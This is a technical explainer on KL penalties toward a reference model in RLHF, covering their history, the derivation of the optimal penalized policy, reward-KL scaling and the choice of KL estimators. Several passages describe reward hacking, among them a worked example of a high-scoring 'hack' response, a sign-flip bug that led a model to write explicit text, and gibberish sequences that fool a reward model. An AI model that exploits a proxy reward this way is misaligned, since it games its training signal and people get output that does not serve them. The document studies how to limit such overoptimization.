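# KL penalties toward a pretrained reference model in RLHF: how they work, how to set them, and what they achieve

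## What the KL penalty is and why it was added

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Most developers also subtract from this score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before RLHF. They calculate the movement as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this KL penalty the most popular way, as of 2026, to keep RLHF from changing a model too much.

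### The training pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but answering a question is a different skill. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The paper's outline of this process has become the standard one.

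They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those rankings. The usual assumption behind the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x depends only on the gap between their rewards:

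P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the SFT model becomes the policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them without new human labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score only approximates what people want, but training favors whatever raises it.

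InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is designed to make several updates from each batch of samples while removing the incentive for large changes in any action's probability. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces each according to how its score compares with the group's average, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to predict rewards. Best-of-n, as defined in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,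 Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the policy on preference pairs with a classification loss and needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the policy.

The KL penalty in RLHF is easy to confuse with the one in a variant of PPO. Schulman and colleagues measured the KL between the policy just before an update and the policy after it, which limits the size of each update. Over thousands of small updates, the policy can still move very far from where it started. The RLHF penalty discourages this cumulative drift by measuring the KL from a fixed reference model.

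### KL divergence and the penalized reward

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A log ratio of 3 nats means the outcome is about 20 times as probable under P as under Q.

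Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each 50%, and after training the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. Averaging over the policy's samples yields

0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

Averaging over the reference's samples yields

0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

The KL divergence between the same two models is 0.37 or 0.51 nats, depending on which model the samples come from. This asymmetry is one reason KL is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it one.

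The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's samples, while the forward KL averages over the reference's samples. Suppose the reference produces A and B equally often. If the policy stops producing B altogether, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is infinite. If B is instead gibberish that the reference produces 0.1% of the time, and the policy produces it half the time, the reverse KL is 2.76 nats and the forward KL is 0.69. The RLHF penalty is therefore large when the policy often writes things the reference would almost never write, and fairly small when it drops things the reference would often write.

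In training, the penalty enters as a deduction from the reward. With π for the policy, ρ for the reference and β (beta) for the coefficient that sets the strength of the pull, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the penalized reward as

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Averaged over the policy's own samples, the deduction equals β times the reverse KL, but for a single response it can be positive or negative. In the 90/10 example with β = 0.1, response A loses about 0.06 and response B gains about 0.16, because the policy produces B less often than the reference does. β sets how much reward is deducted per nat. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference's samples and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles, so a summary that the policy had made 20 times as probable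 lost about 0.3 of a standard deviation of reward. The policy that maximizes this objective is exactly a reweighted copy of the reference. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO adds an estimate of the KL directly to the training loss, a difference that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.

### From melodies to language models

Penalizing an agent for diverging from a prior policy is an older idea from KL control, a branch of control theory. Earlier methods used the agent's own previous policy or a uniform distribution as the prior. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a network trained on data. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, but its music was dull, with 63% of the notes in excessively repeated runs. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward built from textbook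 rules of composition, such as staying in key. Because they considered the rules an incomplete measure of a good melody, they kept a frozen copy of the original network as the prior to preserve what the rules left out.

The method almost eliminated excessive repetition, and listeners rated melodies from all three versions above those of the original network. A model trained on the rules alone produced notes with an average log probability of −3.65 under the frozen network. That is about 2.6% per note, roughly what random choice among the 38 available actions would give.

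A second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, was less successful. The researchers noticed that a model could exploit the reward with trivial strings, such as a long chain of carbon atoms, and patched the reward by hand. The final model still tended to generate simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The researchers attributed this partly to carbon already being highly probable under the pretrained network. The KL penalty offers little protection against shortcuts that are already probable under the reference model, because using them adds little to the KL divergence.

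*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) applied the method to chatbots. The reward combined a bonus for asking questions with signals such as positive sentiment in the user's replies, laughter and longer conversations. Without the penalty, the model asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token maximum, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" The penalized model wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Human raters scored each bot on five seven-point scales, and the penalized models totaled 14.0 to 14.7, against 11.1 to 11.9 for comparable models without the penalty.

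That comparison supports using the penalty if one is already doing reinforcement learning. Compared with the pretrained prior itself, the trained models drew better reactions from users but no better ratings of quality, which the researchers attributed to rewards that missed much of what makes a conversation good. Unlike in later RLHF, the models learned from a fixed batch of past conversations and could not try anything new, so the prior was also there to keep them away from replies that the batch had no evidence about.

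Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers for the KL constraint. They added a much larger pretrained model, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and a reward model fitted to explicit human choices among four candidate texts. They held β constant in some runs and adjusted it automatically to reach a target KL in others.

### The stated purposes

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. One is that it acts as an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the connection shows when the log ratio is split in two:

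−β·log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) = β·log ρ(y|x) − β·log π(y|x)

The term with ρ raises the reward of text that is probable under the reference. The term with π raises the reward of responses that the policy rarely produces, which discourages it from collapsing onto a few responses. *Sequence Tutor* includes a variant with only the ρ term, and its optimal policy is deterministic, so it chooses the same best note every time.

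The penalty also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. A reward model trained on comparisons between the reference model's samples is unreliable on very different text, and an unconstrained policy will eventually find some that it scores too highly. Another remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons of the current policy's samples and refitting the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also did this, and it helped with summarization but made little difference on their simpler tasks, where the model continued a passage of fiction in a given style.

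In those style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task. The researchers asked labelers to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, or the most vividly descriptive one. They didn't ask whether it followed from the passage, and relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. This worked with only 5,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Runs with no penalty produced gibberish, as did runs that replaced it with a plain entropy bonus, which suggests that the pull toward the reference's own text kept the samples coherent.

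A training accident showed that the KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without making its behavior good. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the model was optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening passage was innocent.

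Later papers gave only some of these reasons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites the entropy bonus and the validity of the reward model. It leaves out coherence, presumably because the labelers judged each summary as a whole and the reward already covered it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues mention only overoptimization of the reward model, in which the policy's score rises without an improvement in quality. Rafailov and colleagues again cite both the reward model's accuracy and the diversity of outputs.

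### In what sense the reference stands for human text

People often describe the KL penalty as tying the model to human language. Minimizing the standard next-token loss on a body of text is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from the distribution of that text to the model. Lambert derives this for SFT, and the same algebra applies to pretraining. A pretrained model therefore approximates the distribution of what people wrote, so a penalty for moving away from it roughly penalizes text that people would not have written.

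The KL penalty keeps the policy close to human writing only roughly, because no human text enters the calculation. The penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the policy's own response, so wherever the reference misjudges human writing, the penalty reproduces the error. Ouyang and colleagues experimented with a more direct tie to human text by adding a separate term to the objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to documents from the pretraining data. They did this to reverse drops in performance on standard language benchmarks.

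The reference is also seldom the unmodified pretrained model. Even Ziegler and colleagues lowered the pretrained model's sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the more likely tokens, and for the style tasks they first fine-tuned it on a collection of books. Stiennon and colleagues measured KL from an SFT model trained on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. InstructGPT's reference was also an SFT model, GPT-3 fine-tuned on contractors' demonstrations.

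People wrote the fine-tuning data in those cases, but a model can also generate it. *DeepSeekMath* includes experiments with rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model samples answers to mathematics questions and then trains on the correct ones. A reference produced this way has learned partly from machine-written text. When no SFT model is available for DPO, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting the reference to the preferred responses in the comparison data, which in the standard pipeline are also sampled from a model. Lambert reports that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In the latter case, the penalty pulls the policy toward a model that reinforcement learning has already moved away from its pretraining text.

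## The policy that the penalized objective asks for

For a given reference model, reward and coefficient β, exactly one policy maximizes the penalized reward. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. We can use this formula to work out which responses the training favors, what happens when the reward is wrong, and how much reward a policy can gain for a given amount of KL. Training runs only approximate this policy.

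### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt, and write π(y) and ρ(y) for the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to response y. The objective is the average reward minus β times the reverse KL:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Both terms are averages over the policy's samples, so they combine into one sum. Taking out a factor of −β and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β) gives

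J(π) = −β · Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / (ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) )

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the quantities ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) don't usually sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π*:

Z = Σ ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) with Z·π*(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum, β·log Z, when π equals π*. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation for responses to a prompt, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

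For any two responses a and b, Z cancels out:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( ρ(a) / ρ(b) ) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt therefore changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value such as β = 0.1 means little unless the scale of the reward is also known. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward to derive the DPO loss.

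Some developers fix a KL budget instead of a coefficient. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the best policy within a budget has the same form, with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget.

Sampling from π* is hard even with the formula, because Z is a sum over every possible response. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, each continuation had 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there were about 10¹¹³ possible continuations. Reinforcement learning can approximate π* without calculating Z.

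### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence and then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π* has this form, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In one of their examples, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r/β) is that probability, and π* is the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With β = 0.5, the probability is squared, which is like conditioning on two independent judges both passing the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also describes β as setting the strength of the update, where a strong penalty gives a modest update.

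This reading also applies to a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. In that formula, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that a person prefers a to b, so at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a over b by the preference odds.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that the penalty is part of the goal. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every response. They concede that one might want only the best output for a task like translation, but answer that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

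"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" credits the success of RLHF to matching a target distribution, not to maximizing reward. It cites two pieces of evidence. Reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades text, and generative distributional control, which minimizes a forward KL to a target and isn't reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This supports the view that a target distribution matters, but the target still depends on the reward, which serves as the evidence in the Bayesian update, so a faulty reward produces a faulty target. The paper also acknowledges that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

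Defining the target policy π* is most useful in practice for distinguishing two kinds of failure. The target may be bad, because the reward is wrong or β is badly chosen, or it may be good but training may not reach it.

### Responses that the reference never produces

If ρ(y) = 0, then π*(y) = 0 for any finite reward, just as a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero in Bayesian updating whatever the evidence. A policy that sometimes produced a response with ρ(y) = 0 would have an infinite KL from the reference, so, as *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) observes, it could never be optimal. The reward can, however, remove a response that the reference produces by giving it a score of minus infinity.

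The reference rarely gives a response a probability of exactly zero, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. In practice, the KL penalty discourages rare responses but doesn't rule them out. A policy that always gives response y has a KL of log(1/ρ(y)), which is 4.6 nats if the reference gives that response 1% of the time and 115 nats if its probability is 10⁻⁵⁰.

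*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a search for token sequences that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, scores highly. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Producing it just 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. No sensible value of β would make that worthwhile, so the penalty is very effective against this kind of gibberish.

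### A worked example

The penalty is much less effective against a bad response that the reference already gives now and then. To see this, it helps to distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score that training optimizes, from the gold reward, which stands for what people really want. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
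|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 0 |

The reward model scores responses A, B and C correctly. Response D is a hack, meaning it gets a high proxy reward without being any good.

At β = 1, the reference probabilities are multiplied by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(4) ≈ 54.6. The products are 0.600, 0.815, 0.665 and 0.546, and their sum, Z, is 2.626. Dividing each product by Z gives the optimal policy. Its KL from the reference is the average proxy reward divided by β, minus log Z, or 1.648 − 0.966 ≈ 0.68 nats. The same steps for other values of β give:

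| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| β = 2 | 0.425 | 0.350 | 0.173 | 0.052 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| β = 1 | 0.228 | 0.310 | 0.253 | 0.208 | 0.68 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.131 | 0.794 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 0.32 |

At β = 2, the useless response A has lost probability to all three others, and the gold reward is higher than under the reference. As β falls from 2 to 1, B loses a little probability too, but C gains more than B loses, so the gold reward keeps rising. It peaks at about 0.82 when β is very close to 1. By β = 0.5, the hack has gained so much probability that the gold reward is lower than under the reference. The proxy reward rises throughout as β falls, so a developer who watched only that number would miss the decline.

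The hack, D, becomes more probable than the best response, C, once β drops below 2/log 9 ≈ 0.91. This follows from the formula for two responses, since C is nine times as probable as D under the reference and D's proxy reward is higher by 2. If the reference produced D only once in a million responses, with A's probability increased to make up the difference, D would have a probability of about 0.04% at β = 0.5 and the gold reward would be about 1.6. How low β can safely go depends on how rare the hacks are under the reference, which developers seldom know in advance.

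### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

For many rewards, the price of each further gain rises in a regular way. Suppose the rewards of the reference's responses follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(r/β) and rescaling yields another Gaussian with the same spread, whose mean is higher by σ²/β. The KL between two Gaussians of equal spread is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ². Because the optimal policy reweights responses only according to their reward, this is also the KL between the policy and the reference. So

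gain = σ²/β

KL = gain² / (2σ²)

gain = σ · √(2·KL)

Halving β doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL. The first nat of KL raises the reward by 1.41 standard deviations, the second adds only 0.59, and a gain of 4 standard deviations requires 8 nats.

No other policy can do better at the same KL. Since β·log Z is the highest value that the objective can take, and in the Gaussian case it equals the reference's mean reward plus σ²/(2β), every policy satisfies

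gain ≤ β·KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2·KL), where it equals σ·√(2·KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use essentially this argument. They also derive a limit on the gold reward when preference data is scarce. In their model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent Gaussians, so comparisons reveal nothing about responses that were not compared. With M comparisons, the gain in gold reward is at most

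σ · √( 2 · min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if p is 1, the ceiling from 300,000 comparisons stops rising at 13.3 nats. Real reward models do generalize to responses they haven't seen, so the exact figure shouldn't be taken as a setting for a training run.

Mroueh proves the square-root bound for any reward, exactly Gaussian or not, that is sub-Gaussian under the reference, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under a Gaussian with parameter σ. No training algorithm can beat this bound. If the reward has somewhat fatter tails, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL.

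In the four-response example, the optimal policies gain 0.39, 1.13 and 2.98 in proxy reward at the three values of β, while a Gaussian reward distribution with the same standard deviation would allow only 0.34, 0.87 and 1.92. The gains are larger because of the hack, whose reward is 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. The reference model produces the hack once in a hundred draws, whereas a Gaussian would produce a reward that high about once in a million.

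The square-root law fails if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL. For instance, if the reference produces a response with a reward of 1,000 once in a million times, a policy that produces it 1% of the time gains about 10 in average reward for about 0.08 nats. They found little sign of heavy tails in practice. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by the Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They caution that future rewards could still be heavy-tailed.

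Researchers saw the square-root pattern in training before Mroueh proved the bound. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their plots of reward against the square root of KL during training were roughly straight lines, and the lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel when the reward model was the same.

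Their penalty typically deducted less than 0.1 from the reward, because β was 0.001 and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Their lines therefore show the progress of nearly unpenalized runs, not the optimal policies at different values of β. Korbak and colleagues list the relation among the things that their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain.

Bai and colleagues explain the straight line by considering small changes to the policy. When a policy moves a small distance from the reference, its reward changes in proportion to that distance and its KL in proportion to the distance squared, so the change in reward is proportional to √KL. They infer that most of their training stayed in this regime, and suggest that a run on the straight line may be concentrating on behavior the model already had instead of learning new skills. The Gaussian calculation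 gives a straight line without assuming a small change, so the line alone doesn't show that the change was small. Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward. Mroueh's theorem confirms that a limit of this shape exists for sub-Gaussian rewards, though a run could follow a straight line well below it.

### What a finite run reaches

Ziegler and colleagues measured how far PPO falls short of the optimum. They trained a 124-million-parameter model to continue passages of fiction. The reward was known. It was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. To estimate the best possible reward at each KL, they sampled many continuations from the reference and reweighted them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, as in their main experiments, PPO was still significantly below the estimated optimal curve.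 More training largely closed the gap, which suggests that the runs had stopped too early.

They could check only the low-KL part of the curve because reweighting needs, as a rule of thumb, at least e^KL samples, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. Aouad and colleagues also estimate optimal policies by reweighting, using 8,192 responses per prompt. A pool of that size can't represent a KL above log 8,192, or about 9 nats.

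In principle, one can measure how far any trained model is from the optimum. Because J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), the shortfall in the objective, divided by β, is the KL from the policy to the optimum. The difficulty is again computing Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) presents a way to bound log Z from below and above by repeatedly reweighting and resampling partly written texts, although the upper bound requires an exact sample from the optimal distribution. The paper also recommends measuring the reverse KL, KL(π*‖π), which can show whether PPO has dropped kinds of response that the optimum would keep.

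A run can also stall far from the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the penalized objective vanishes when the penalized reward, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/ρ(y)), varies little across the policy's samples. At the optimum it doesn't vary at all. In the example at β = 1, it is 0.966 for all four responses, so moving probability between them gains nothing. But it also varies little at the start of training if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the reference usually writes, and training then progresses slowly even if much better responses exist. While the policy is still close to the reference, a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 2 million samples, however high its reward.

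Chance also affects the KL and reward that a run reaches. In theory, each β corresponds to one KL, and a lower β never gives a lower reward. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compares PPO with another algorithm across a range of coefficients, reports that the final reward did not rise steadily with KL and attributes this to substantial training noise.

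## Estimating the penalty and putting it into training

Part of the noise in these runs comes from the penalty. Developers can't compute the exact KL between two language models over whole responses, so they estimate it from a sample of the policy's responses. Some subtract the estimate from the reward, and others add it to the training loss. The same estimate can pull the policy in opposite directions depending on which they choose.

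### Three estimators

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. The sequence-level KL is therefore the expected sum of the per-token KLs. At a single position, the KL is a sum over the vocabulary, which a computer can calculate exactly. But the expectation is over every text that could come before that position, and there are too many to list.

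The cheapest remedy is to sample responses from the policy and use only the probabilities of the tokens it chose. For a sampled token, let w = ρ/π, the reference's probability divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ · (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is unbiased because its average over the policy's samples is the KL by definition, but single values are often negative and vary widely. k2 is never negative. It is biased, but its average is very close to the KL when the two distributions are similar. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. Since w averages 1 over the policy's samples, k3 is also unbiased, and the added term tends to offset the swings in k1. k3 is never negative either, because log w is at most w − 1.

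Schulman tested k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, k2 was 25% too high on average, and the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

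We can treat A and B in the 90/10 example as tokens at a single position. The reference gives each option 50%, and the KL is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Here k3 is slightly noisier than k1. If the policy had moved only to 60% and 40%, k3's standard deviation would be about 1/36 of k1's. k3's advantage depends on the policy staying close to the reference.

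k3 can be much noisier than k1 when applied to whole responses. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured how far DPO had moved a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, drawing 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The KL was 6.76 nats. The standard deviation of a one-sample estimate, aggregated over prompts, was 0.16 with k1 and 2.54 with k3, and the k3 estimates averaged 6.28. k3 did worse because of rare negative reviews, which the reference was far more likely to write than the policy, making the ratio w enormous. GRPO applies k3 to one token at a time, which keeps most ratios moderate, but a single token can still produce a very large value.

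### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

PPO implementations for RLHF usually put the penalty in the reward. They subtract β times the estimate as a fixed number, and the policy gradient then makes the sampled tokens more or less probable. GRPO instead adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates through the estimate's formula.

Neither is automatically correct. The KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the weights changes both the estimate for each sample and how often each sample appears. Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the gradient of any such average as two terms, with k for the estimator:

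∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

The loss placement supplies only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as given. The reward placement supplies only the second.

In the 90/10 example, suppose a single weight sets the log odds of A over B. The true gradient of the KL with respect to that weight is 0.20. It is positive, so reducing the KL means making A less probable, back toward 50%. The estimators give these average gradients:

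| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| k3 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

k1 is correct in the reward and useless in the loss. The reference's probability doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it drops out of the derivative, and what remains is noise with an average of zero. k3 measures the KL without bias, yet in the reward it pushes this policy further from the reference. In the loss it gives 0.40, which is the gradient of the forward KL at this token. Adding k3 in both places gives the correct 0.20.

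k2 underestimates the KL here by 23%, but its gradient in the loss is exactly right. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, proved that this holds generally: k2 in the loss has the same expected gradient as k1 in the reward when training is on-policy, meaning that the samples come from the current policy. The derivative of ½(log w)² is −log w times the gradient of log π, and −log w is just k1.

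With k3 in the loss, the multiplier is 1 − w instead of −log w. The two nearly agree when w is close to 1, so Liu and colleagues call k3 in the loss a biased first-order approximation. Suppose the policy gives a token 50% and the reference gives it 1%. The correct multiplier is 3.9, but k3 gives 0.98 and can never exceed 1. If the probabilities are swapped, the correct multiplier is −3.9 and k3 gives −49. GRPO's penalty is therefore weak against tokens that the policy greatly overproduces, and it can cause very large updates on tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing.

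The proof treats a whole response as a single action, whereas most code works token by token. Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that with k1 in the reward, the multiplier on each token is the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. With a per-token KL in the loss, the multiplier is that token's log ratio alone. If a harmless opening word tends to lead the policy into gibberish, the penalty in the reward discourages the opening word too, but the per-token penalty in the loss acts only on the gibberish. So even with k2, a per-token loss doesn't follow the full gradient of the sequence-level KL.

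### What happened in training runs

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 7,300 problems with β = 0.5. Runs with k1 in the loss were nearly indistinguishable from runs with no penalty, as expected from its zero gradient. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with k3, and rewards and response lengths varied less.

In a broader comparison, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset of competition problems. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer, and they tested four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse for both models at every β. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable for Qwen at β = 0.3 and 1, and for Llama at every value except 0.1. With k1 in the loss and four updates from each batch of samples, Qwen collapsed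 at every β.

Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage on two mathematics tests averaged 6.21% for Qwen and 15.94% for Llama. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain, it averaged 19.06% for Qwen and 3.65% for Llama. In a further Qwen experiment, placing either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone. Since k3 performed well once its gradient was correct, this supports the view that the gradient was the problem. The researchers could not fully explain why k3 in the loss alone did worse. It kept the forward KL lower and the policy's entropy higher, but neither directly accounts for worse answers.

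Zhang and Ba argue instead that the penalty belongs in the loss when responses are long and rewards reliable, because penalizing each token for the divergence of later tokens doesn't help in that setting. On question answering with a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 31.2% with ordinary GRPO and 10.6% with WARP, a method that uses a sequence-level KL. But WARP is a separate algorithm, so the difference can't be attributed to the KL term alone. In experiments by Shah and colleagues that do isolate the KL term, k1 in the reward worked better, at least for mathematics problems with responses of up to a few thousand tokens.

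### Samples from an outdated policy

Many training systems reuse each batch for several updates, or generate responses on separate machines while training continues. The samples then come from an older version of the policy, which makes training off-policy. If the policy in the example gave A 70% and B 30% when it produced the samples, the average of k1 would be −0.07 instead of 0.37.

The standard correction is to multiply each token's estimate by an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. In the example, this restores the average to 0.37. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO applies such a weight to the reward and penalty together. Liu and colleagues point out that implementations with the penalty in the loss usually omit the weight.

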